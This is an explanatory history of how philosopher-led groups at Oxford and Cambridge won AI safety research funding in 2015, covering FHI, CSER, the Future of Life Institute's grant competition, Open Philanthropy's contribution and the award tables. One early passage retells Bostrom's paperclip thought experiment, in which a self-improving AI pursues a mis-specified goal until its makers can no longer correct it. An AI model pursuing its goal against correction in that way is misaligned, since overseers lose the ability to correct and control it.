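# Philosopher-led bids for AI safety research funding in 2015

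## Who were the philosophers asking for money, and what had they built by 2015?

In 2015 two research funders made awards to groups led by philosophers who had argued in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in the Boston area, recommended $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, with Nick Bostrom of Oxford as lead applicant. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), directed by Huw Price. Bostrom had run a research institute at Oxford since 2005, and Price had run one at Cambridge since 2012. Both institutes depended on gifts and short grants.

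The philosophers argued that people may one day build machines that surpass human abilities across the board, and that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Such a machine would pursue whatever goal its makers had built into it, and a slightly wrong goal, pursued with great skill, could end in catastrophe. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) retells, is a system whose task is to raise the output of a paperclip factory. If the system can also improve itself, it ends by turning the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. By that stage its makers may have no way of correcting it, so they need to get the goal right beforehand, and working out how to do so may take decades. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), a profile of the Cambridge group, reports that in the spring of 2015 some leading developers expected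 human-level AI within 30 to 40 years, while others thought it might take 300. The applicants saw that uncertainty as a reason to start early.

### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who also studied physics and computational neuroscience. He took his doctorate at the London School of Economics, taught at Yale, and came to Oxford in 2003 on a two-year British Academy postdoctoral fellowship, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He studied what he calls existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

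Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology and then turned to writing about the future. Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, though one story holds that he won Martin over by talking about existential risk at a dinner where the university had seated them together. Nobody now remembers which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, enough for a few people for three years.

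The Future of Humanity Institute announced on its first web page that it meant to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. They still produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007.

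AI became a central concern later, partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in Oxford in January 2011. FHI hired two researchers for technical work on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and became a bestseller.

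*Superintelligence* is a scholarly monograph that also served as public advocacy. It opens with a fable in which sparrows search for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl as a servant, and ignore the one bird who wants them to learn owl-taming first. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Sandberg dates a substantial rise in FHI's funding to the book's success. He is an insider, and the timing does not prove that the book caused the rise, but the institute had worked on the subject for years without attracting money on that scale, which is some evidence that it did.

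Oxford had already treated Bostrom's public work as an asset. British universities submit evidence of their research's effects outside academia to a national assessment, which helps determine how the government shares out research money. One of Oxford's philosophy submissions, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, listed Bostrom's lectures, interviews and advice to companies and government bodies, along with a BBC article of April 2013 that drew 1.2 million readers in a day. Much of this is evidence of attention and shows little about whether any policy changed. His advice to the insurer Amlin in 2010 is harder to discount, because it helped bring in research money. Amlin was impressed enough to put £900,000 into a joint project with FHI on systemic risk, the danger that one shared weakness brings down a whole industry.

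### Price, Tallinn and the Cambridge centre

Huw Price came to the subject late, after making his reputation with work on time, causation and the foundations of quantum theory. He had held chairs at Sydney and Edinburgh before he moved to Cambridge in 2011.

That year Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software engineer and co-founder of Skype. When Price asked what he did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Price told Hebden that he had jumped at the chance to talk to a founder of Skype, and was startled to hear this worry from somebody so successful in the computer industry. He told the story in a *New York Times* essay in January 2013, and it became the standard account of how the Cambridge work began. *Philosophy, AI, and our Responsibility to the Future*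 (2018), the ANU School of Philosophy's notice for a lecture by Price, traces both later Cambridge centres to that taxi ride.

The taxi ride would have led to little without Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and Master of Trinity College, where Price was now a fellow. Rees had written about threats to humanity's future. He and Price arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, where the three met and agreed to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its website went up in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, CSER covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

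According to Oxford's assessment document, however, Bostrom's work inspired the Cambridge centre. The two accounts are compatible. Tallinn occasionally visited FHI, and Bostrom became an external adviser to CSER. In November 2012 CSER took on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, who turned it from a website into an organisation and became its executive director. Sandberg calls him "instrumental in making it real". He later developed the Leverhulme proposal at CSER. The joint Oxford and Cambridge bid in 2015 therefore combined two groups that had shared people and ideas from the start.

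Price's own contribution was to make the topic respectable. CSER recruited an advisory board that included Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. Price said openly that he wanted eminent names "to counter any perception of flakiness". He told Hebden that AI risk had become much more of a mainstream topic in two years, partly thanks to CSER. But he was a founder assessing his own centre, and *Superintelligence* appeared in the same two years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to CSER. Still, few new centres in any field could match the advisory board that a funder would have seen in 2015.

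CSER had no research staff. In April 2015 Hebden still described it as a network of people rather than a physical place. It ran a monthly seminar series, which opened with a debate on whether laboratories should make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and it had helped organise a meeting with the German government and workshops on biotechnology and flu research.

### How a British university pays its researchers

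Whether advocacy can produce an academic post depends on the kind of post. An established post is one that the university commits to fund without an end date. The salary comes from the university's general income or from an endowment, which is capital that the university invests in order to spend the returns. When the holder retires, somebody else fills the post. A fixed-term post ends on a set date. Notices in Cambridge's official gazette, the *Cambridge University Reporter*, show the difference. *Election, appointments, reappointments, and grants of title* (2007) lists a new lecturer in chemistry as appointed "until the retiring age", while *Appointments and grants of title* (2007) lists a clinical lecturer in medicine as appointed "for four years".

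Most posts that depend on a research grant are fixed-term because the grant runs out. The researcher who leads the bid, the principal investigator, is accountable to the funder for the money, but the university is the employer and handles the contracts. The university may also take a share of the grant, the overhead, towards general costs such as buildings, libraries and administration. A £1 million grant with an overhead of 15 per cent of the total leaves £850,000 for research. Once the grant ends, the university has no obligation to keep paying for the work, however well it has gone.

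An FHI advertisement, preserved in the Moral Machines blog post *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), offered a two-year research fellowship on a salary scale of £28,839 to £38,757. The fellow would pursue independent research, assist Bostrom with his, and do some examining and administration for the Faculty of Philosophy. One reader, expecting stiff competition, commented that he hoped the institute would need someone again in about two years. FHI generally employed staff on temporary contracts, as Ough found. In return, they did not have to teach and, as time went on, faced less pressure to publish in the usual journals.

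The arrangement suited Bostrom's idea of research, though it also kept FHI at the edge of the faculty. He wanted an agenda that could move from enhancement to AI within a few years. He complained about the faculty's attitude to hiring, using the example of a post in ancient philosophy: somebody teaches the subject, retires 40 years later, and the faculty hires another person to teach it. Though a caricature, this is a fair description of what established posts are for. They cover subjects that a university expects to teach indefinitely, and in 2015 existential risk was not one of them.

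Price held a secure post, the Bertrand Russell Professorship of Philosophy at Cambridge, which had existed since 1896. More than 80 donors, including Trinity College, had recently endowed it, ensuring that it would exist in perpetuity, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*. Price took up the chair in 2011, before CSER existed and four years before either bid, and held it until he retired in 2020, when Alexander Bird succeeded him. He was appointed for his earlier philosophy rather than for anything he had said about AI. The chair gave him a salary and the standing to campaign, so his career didn't depend on either funder.

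Bostrom's position was weaker than his title suggests. Oxford made him Professor of Applied Ethics in 2008, but this was a "title of distinction", which brought no change in salary or duties. According to the Wikipedia article *Titles of distinction awarded by the University of Oxford*, the university began conferring such titles in the 1990s because it had many distinguished academics and few established chairs. His professorship therefore did not oblige Oxford to fund a chair in existential risk, for him or for a successor. The terms of his contract are less certain. Foresight for Development's biography, *Nick Bostrom*, calls him a James Martin Research Fellow as well as director, so Martin's gift may have paid for him at some stage. Bostrom says that his Oxford professorship and his directorship both ended in 2024, the year Oxford closed FHI. That is consistent with a job tied to the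 institute, but does not show whether his contract had an end date.

Any jobs that Price's advocacy created would therefore go to other people. Bostrom had already created jobs for himself and a handful of colleagues by persuading Martin to fund an institute in 2005, but the institute needed a new donor every few years.

### The money up to 2015

Sandberg gives FHI's income in its first decade by donor:

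| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, for work on systemic risk | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

Martin's gift created the Oxford Martin School. The sums total between £4.2 million and £4.4 million, or around £400,000 a year. The range depends on whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. The true total is higher because these sums leave out the European project on enhancement. Even so, the Leverhulme award alone was more than twice what these donors gave FHI in a decade.

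The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, and the programme that followed ran only to 2014. When FHI researchers went to FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the institute's main source of income for nine years had stopped. The largest remaining contract on Sandberg's list was with Amlin, for research on insurance.

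CSER had far less. Tallinn provided seed money, and Ó hÉigeartaigh then set out to raise the rest. He told Hebden that people wrongly assumed Cambridge would pay for a centre because it had famous names attached. An application for European research funds had failed. By April 2015 he had raised enough from grants and individual donors to pay for three postdoctoral researchers, who were to start by the summer, and he had larger applications under way.

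## What did the Future of Life Institute offer, and how did it choose?

FLI's grant competition grew out of the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. FLI had been founded only in 2014, and unpaid volunteers did nearly all its work. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five founders, also co-founded CSER, the Cambridge group that later entered the competition. He paid for the conference, and CSER helped to organise it.

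### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's pledge

Seventy-nine people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January to look for research that would help people gain from future AI while avoiding its dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from passing on a speaker's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee made up largely of AI specialists, including the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

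The programme covered the economy, the law, and how and when people might build human-level AI. A session on the Sunday afternoon was about the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that they soon far surpass human abilities. Speakers in that session included Bostrom, Tallinn, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also attended the conference.

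The participants produced a document on research priorities and an open letter calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) recalls that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that essentially everyone at the conference signed. People who travel to such a conference are more likely than most to sign, so their signatures are weak evidence about the field at large. The later signatures are better evidence, as more than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, including research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

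Musk announced a gift of $10 million on 15 January. In the press statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel 2015), he explained that he was giving because leading AI researchers were now saying that safety was important. The letter may well have decided the matter for him, but he was already interested in the subject. He had praised *Superintelligence* in public, and CSER (2015) welcomed the gift as coming from one of its own advisers. CSER also reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI, with economics, law, ethics and policy sharing the rest, so the philosophers would be competing for the smaller part.

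### What the call would pay for

FLI published its request for proposals on 22 January, a week after the pledge. It offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million and kept the rest for later rounds. This was a large sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, at about $1 million each, so the first round equalled about three years of their combined budgets.

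The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals offered two kinds of grant, according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Project Grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for small teams working on a defined piece of research for up to three years. Center Grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for setting up a new research centre, which could span several institutions and pass money on to them. Another version of the call, in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $2 million as the upper figure for a centre.

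Projects could come from any field, but FLI would consider a centre only if it worked on AI policy, including forecasting. It wanted applicants to map the possible policies, from industry guidelines to binding worldwide regulation, and work out how to judge them. They would then spend most of their effort comparing the policies, with detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each. This ruled out a computer science department's bid for a centre on safe machine learning, but Bostrom's institute could apply with little change of direction because it had spent a decade on long-range questions about technology.

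Reviewers applied two tests, which FLI called "topical" and "impactful", to every proposal. Topical research aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI came to far surpass its current abilities. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher helping FLI run the competition, compared capability and safety research to the work of two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one who tries to make the reactor more efficient and one who makes sure it doesn't blow up. Dewey thought that the large technology companies were already paying for plenty of capability research.

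The second test was the expected benefit per dollar. Reviewers were to weigh scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, the team's qualifications, the effect on people's careers and the tightness of the budget. They were also to consider whether the work would reach the general public. Under these rules, Bostrom's bestseller and Price's newspaper essays counted in an applicant's favour, though a conventional research funder might have treated them as a distraction from scholarship.

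FLI also wanted to fund research that other funders would turn down because it was speculative, long-term or outside the mainstream. It warned in its call for proposals that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, and vice versa. CSER had already failed to win European research funds, but the feature of its work that made ordinary funding difficult was almost a requirement for FLI's grants.

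The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) ruled out "fishing for money", the organisers' term for repackaging an existing research programme to fit the theme of the call. They would not fund such proposals, or renew any they had funded by mistake. The rule threatened computer scientists, who had existing programmes on other subjects, more than it threatened people who had been writing about AI risk for years. It was also hard to enforce. By the time of a later review, Open Philanthropy, the competition's second funder, had become more worried about projects that nominally addressed safety while the researchers continued the work they would have done anyway.

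Project Grants could pay for salaries, travel, workshops and replacement teaching, but not for expensive computing equipment. A university could take at most 15 per cent of the grant as overhead. FLI argued that $250,000 from it would buy as much research as a considerably larger federal grant, because an American university would take a bigger share of the federal money. If a university refused the terms, FLI could suggest another organisation to administer the grant.

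Anyone could lead a bid, with or without a doctorate or a university position. But an applicant at a university needed two signatures on the full proposal, one from the head of department and one from "a department host with a post exceeding the duration of the grant". A researcher on a two-year contract could therefore lead a three-year project if a colleague whose post outlasted the grant signed as host. FLI presumably wanted someone to remain responsible for the project if the lead applicant left. The rule did not require the university to create a post, or to keep the applicant or anyone hired with the money after the grant ended.

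FLI did not guarantee funding for a grant's full three years. Each multi-year award was formally a series of one-year grants, and a committee would review it annually. FLI expected the committee to stop some awards, cut others and increase a few. Open Philanthropy later concluded, partly from what grantees told it, that a single multi-year grant would have made it easier to plan hires and get the university to approve them.

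FLI was also likely to give applicants for a centre substantial comments on their initial proposals, whereas project applicants would generally get none. It would invite no more than one full proposal from any closely associated group, which gave FHI and CSER, as closely linked institutes, a practical reason to bid together.

### From nearly 300 proposals to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) and the call give most of the dates. The late June date for the panel's meeting comes from Open Philanthropy's account.

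| Date in 2015 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 22 January | FLI publishes the call |
| 1 March | Deadline for initial proposals: a summary of 300–500 words for a project or 500–1,000 for a centre, a draft budget and the lead applicant's CV |
| About 21 March | FLI invites selected applicants to write full proposals |
| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals: up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, with a detailed budget |
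| Late June | The review panel meets and settles the awards |
| 1 July | FLI announces the winners |
| 1 September | Grants begin |

One-year grants would end on 31 August 2016 and longer ones on 31 August 2018. Applicants had 38 days to write an initial proposal, and those FLI invited to submit a full proposal had about eight weeks to write it.

The short first stage drew in people who would not have written a long application on the off chance of winning. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Donates $10M To Help Save Humankind From The Robots* (2015) reported FLI's promise that anybody could apply and the best ideas would win. In the LessWrong forum thread *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, the writer Kaj Sotala said he had too many ideas to choose from. One was to combine findings about human values from philosophy, economics and neuroscience. Another user told him that FLI was unlikely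 to put much money into that question, since it seemed to prefer projects closer to computer code. Sotala was comfortable with "vague philosophizing" but less sure he could do rigorous technical work. He submitted a project on whether machines could learn concepts as people do, reached the second round, and won $20,000. The user who advised him had no part in the judging, but the advice shows what at least some potential applicants believed about a philosopher's chances.

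FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, as is usual. It described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry. It did not mention philosophy among their fields. For the second round, it sent full proposals to outside experts, then a panel ranked the proposals and adjusted budgets. According to the annual report, there were 16 reviewers.

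The applicants asked for $105 million in all, an average of about $350,000 each. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners from almost 300 proposals, a success rate of about one in eight. FLI awarded about 6% of the money requested, roughly half the success rate for proposals.

FLI has given several totals for the round. Its press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives about $7 million, its annual report gives $7.1 million, and a later page gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The later page's total may be lower because FLI reduced or ended some grants at the yearly reviews, as it had warned it might. The listed amounts are also recommendations, because Musk's money sat in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity where the donor's side proposes grants and the charity makes them. FLI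 proposed the grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation checked the recipients and paid them.

### Open Philanthropy's money and influence

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project and now Coefficient Giving, named AI risk as a priority in March 2015. It followed the competition closely so that it could add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the initial proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals without money. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and at the panel's meeting in late June it settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal that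 the panel considered among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy wanted to fund extra projects, but it also feared that talented people would lose interest in AI safety if they were rejected in the first formal call for mainstream academic research on the subject. It accepted that some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere.

It also wanted to get around a condition on Musk's gift. FLI could spend only $2 million of the $6 million in each of the three years, and most applicants asked for the same amount every year, so any short project would leave money unspent. For example, if FLI gave $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects and $1.5 million to three-year projects, the three-year projects would need another $1.5 million in each of the next two years. FLI would spend $5 million in all, leaving $1 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction.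 Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects, partly by spreading them over a longer period. By the end of 2015 FLI had paid out around $2.6 million in research grants, more than Musk's yearly limit would have allowed on its own.

The condition favoured long, steady grants. A centre that spent $1.5 million evenly over three years would use $500,000 a year, a quarter of Musk's annual allowance, and would leave no gap in the later years.

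Amodei influenced the choice of winners more directly. He argued for 11 proposals to advance from the first round, and 10 did. Four of the 10 won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy believes, but is not certain, that these proposals would not have advanced without him. It also estimates that about eight of the 37 winners were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. If those eight included none of the four Amodei had supported, as many as 12 of the 37 would not have won grants without Open Philanthropy. The number may well be smaller, since FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by reducing other grants.

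Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions but less happy with the process, which it thought suffered from a compressed timetable and too little advance planning. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, and others did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15 per cent overhead with their universities. Another difficulty between the two funders was that FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on the quality of the proposals. Lempel and his colleagues found considerably fewer very strong proposals in the first round than they had expected from FLI's summary of its reviewers' opinions.

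The sharpest complaint was about budgets. After the first round, FLI emailed the remaining applicants that a $250,000 project stood a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. It urged them to do whatever they could to reduce their budgets. A 15-page proposal for $100,000 was a poor use of a leading laboratory's time. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. They stayed in, but some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure had contributed, though it had not been able to ask those who left. It suspected that the pressure might also help explain why few winning projects involved deep learning, which was already at the front of AI research.

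The awards were consistent with the email. The 32 Project Grants averaged just under $149,000, and the largest was $342,727. Ten were below the call's approximate minimum of $100,000. The one Center Grant showed no sign of the pressure. It was $1.5 million, the top of the range in the main version of the call.

### Computer scientists and philosophers among the winners

The call for proposals included a rough forecast of how the money would be divided between fields. The table compares that forecast with the awards, sorted by the subject of each project. A few projects could be classified differently. For example, a project on autonomous weapons is listed under law and ethics but could equally count as policy, which would move two per cent of the total.

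| Field | Share FLI expected | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | about 50% | 24 | $3,831,833 | 57% |
| Policy and forecasting | about 20% | 4 | $1,768,980 | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | about 15% | 5 | $655,210 | 10% |
| Education and conferences | about 15% | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

Computer scientists did somewhat better than forecast. Russell won the largest Project Grant, for work on machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Others proposed to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended, to make robots explain their decisions, or to build systems that recognize when they can't handle a situation. Policy also did better than forecast, but only because of the Oxford–Cambridge centre. Without it, policy and forecasting would have received $268,980, or four per cent of FLI's total awards.

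The 13 awards outside computer science were these:

| Lead applicant | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | Building moral judgement into AI | $200,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
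| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Which AI safety work to do first | $119,670 |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for autonomous systems | $116,974 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Training AI students in careful reasoning | $111,757 |
| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Routes to superintelligence and how to make them safer | $100,000 |
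| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme for gifted school students | $88,050 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax policy in an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | One-day summit on AI and jobs | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | Forecasting progress in AI | $49,310 |

Grace's award, the smallest of these sums, paid for very little. She wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that, with a further $8,700 from FHI, it would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016 and leave some money for workshops and a website.

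Apart from the centre, philosophy was prominent in four of the awards. Asaro's project was the most traditional. He wanted to settle who is responsible when a self-driving car or an automated shopping assistant causes harm. To do so, he first had to work out what it means for a machine to act, intend or be at fault. He would then survey the existing law and write a book with recommendations. Asaro partly shared Bostrom's larger worry. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* quotes him as expecting AI systems to be largely indifferent to people and able, if badly designed, to do them great harm. But FLI paid him to work on a problem that courts might face within a few years.

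The Duke project brought together philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists. It started from the premise that most AI systems choose actions by their consequences alone, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and family roles. The team planned to collect such features from moral philosophy and surveys of ordinary people's judgements, and to use machine learning to find others. It would then use game theory and voting theory to decide how a machine should weigh these features when they conflict. Conitzer, who led the project, held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*).

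Wallach's award was in the conference category. The Hastings Center would hold three workshops to bring together engineers and ethicists who often did not know of one another's work, and publish a joint research plan. Wooldridge's team of three at Oxford combined AI, philosophy and applied ethics. They wanted to adapt the ethical codes of medical research to AI, starting with medicine, driverless vehicles and automated trading.

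These four awards come to $621,974, nine per cent of the total. They average about $155,000, close to the average of about $160,000 for the 24 computer science projects. Few philosophers won awards, however, and two of the four went to mixed teams. Francesca Rossi of Padua and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $475,000 between them to build ethical limits into software, about twice what Asaro and Wooldridge together received to work out what the rules should be.

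Some of the winners were close to the people running the competition. Russell and Rossi, who won the two largest Project Grants, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Thirteen of the 37 lead applicants appear in the group photograph from the Puerto Rico conference, and they received half the money. Most of that imbalance comes from the grant to Bostrom's centre. Without it, the other 12 account for a third of the remaining awards and 35 per cent of the remaining money, so going to the conference did not bring a noticeably larger grant. It may have improved the odds of getting one, but we can't calculate that without knowing which participants applied and failed. Russell and Rossi would also have been strong candidates anywhere, since he had co-written the field's textbook and she was president of its main international conference.

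Dewey's position was more delicate because he was still a research fellow at FHI while he helped administer a competition in which FHI's director was applying for the largest grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed his FHI post and said that five applicants were or had been associated with the institute, but it did not describe how the panel dealt with such ties. Administering a competition is different from judging it, and the outside reviewers provided some protection, but a public research council would normally keep an applicant's colleague well away from the process.

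Bostrom's award was almost two and a half times as large as the other four philosophical awards combined. He was the only winner in a category that FLI had closed to technical research. The rejected proposals are confidential, so it is unclear how many other centres the panel had to choose from.

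## What did the Oxford–Cambridge bid promise, and what did it receive?

Bostrom and his Cambridge partners applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for money to found a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy. The centre became known as the Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC), though its name varies between documents. FLI required each finalist to submit, alongside the full proposal, an abstract for academic readers and a summary for everyone else, each of about 200 words. The applicants for the centre seem to have used one text for both. *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the file that FLI posted as the technical abstract, is headed "Project Summary" and runs to 190 words. FLI did not publish the full proposal.

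### The argument for starting early

The applicants argued in five steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in most fields that matter.
2. Unregulated development of such systems could be very dangerous, both because "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments might exploit them and because the systems would have capabilities without precedent.
3. With earlier high-impact technologies, such as nuclear fission, policy often came only after the technology was in use, and this created catastrophic risks.
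4. Safety strategies for AI may take decades to put into effect.
5. People must therefore develop those strategies before broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI becomes feasible.

The history in the third step is accurate but incomplete. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. But a lack of forethought does not fully explain the delay. In 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to plan for international control of atomic weapons, and they rejected the idea. The example shows that late policy can be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that early research leads to better policy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists among the centre's first results a draft paper by Toby Ord on the lessons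 of the atomic bomb.

The fourth step matters most. If governments could adopt adequate safeguards in two years, they could wait until superhuman AI was visibly close. If they needed 30 years, and human-level AI was 30 years away, as some developers then thought, they had to start right away. This step supports a stronger conclusion than the applicants drew, namely that strategies that take decades to implement must be ready decades before superhuman AI arrives.

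Owen Cotton-Barratt, who won a separate FLI grant, set out the opposing considerations in his project summary. People are better at solving problems that are near, and a distant problem will attract more researchers as it approaches, whereas work on a near-term problem has to happen now or not at all. This objection has less force against policy than against engineering, because a treaty depends less than software does on how the eventual systems work, but the applicants did not answer it in their 190 words.

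The bid also relied on governments to enact the centre's policies, yet gave governments as its example of a bad actor. Persuading an irresponsible government to accept limits is a different problem from working out what those limits should be, and probably a harder one.

### How the bid fitted the call

FLI had set three questions for any centre. The summary was a loose fit.

| FLI's question | What the applicants offered in the summary |
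|---|---|
| Which AI policies are worth studying, at what level, how strict, and aimed at software, hardware, projects or people? | Policies for governments, industry leaders and others, with no list of types |
| How should one judge a policy? FLI suggested, for example, whether anyone could check and enforce compliance, and whether the policy would stifle useful technology. | Less risk and more benefit, with no further criteria |
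| Which policies do best, given detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each? | To "formulate, analyze, and test" policies, with no mention of forecasts |

The applicants for the centre named no products in their short text, though they presumably said more in the full proposal. FLI had advised applicants to state what they would produce and in which year, and other winners, such as Asaro and Wallach, named products in their short texts.

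In other respects the applicants went beyond FLI's questions. FLI had asked about AI policy in general, with priority for work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time, but the applicants proposed to focus entirely on AI that advanced. They also proposed to study the "strategic implications" of powerful AI, which covers how states and companies might behave towards one another as well as what rules they should follow. Kumar's list of the centre's early topics illustrates this with arms races, competition between great powers and the question of when to keep dangerous information secret.

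The promise to test policies was the boldest, because nobody can try out a regulation on a technology that does not exist. The centre may have come closest to keeping that promise with a workshop where, according to the Future of Life Institute, participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and then in global security.

The universities described a broader centre than the applicants had in their summary. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a grant for "policy and technical research" by a team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. FHI was already advertising for machine learning researchers. But FLI had reserved its Center Grants for policy, and the summary mentioned neither technical work nor philosophy. In practice the centre did both policy and technical research, and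 by 2016 it counted a technical paper on switching off AI systems safely among its results.

### The size of the award

FLI recommended $1.5 million for its only Center Grant, more than four times the next largest award and about ten times the average Project Grant. This was 21 per cent of the round's total in FLI's annual report, and 23 per cent of the lower total that FLI gave later. It was 22 per cent of the sum of the 37 recommended amounts, which is the safest figure because it uses only recommended amounts.

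The universities announced the grant as £1 million. A pound was worth about $1.56 at the beginning of July 2015, so $1.5 million came to roughly £960,000, which they evidently rounded up. The figure doesn't appear to include two other grants to FHI researchers, which would have raised the total to about £1.18 million. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) also treats those as separate awards.

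Oxford predicted that the money would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The prediction was plausible mainly because the field was small. Spread evenly over three years, the grant came to only about half of FHI's existing annual budget each year, but MIRI, the nearest rival, won less than $300,000 in the same round.

### Two more awards to FHI researchers

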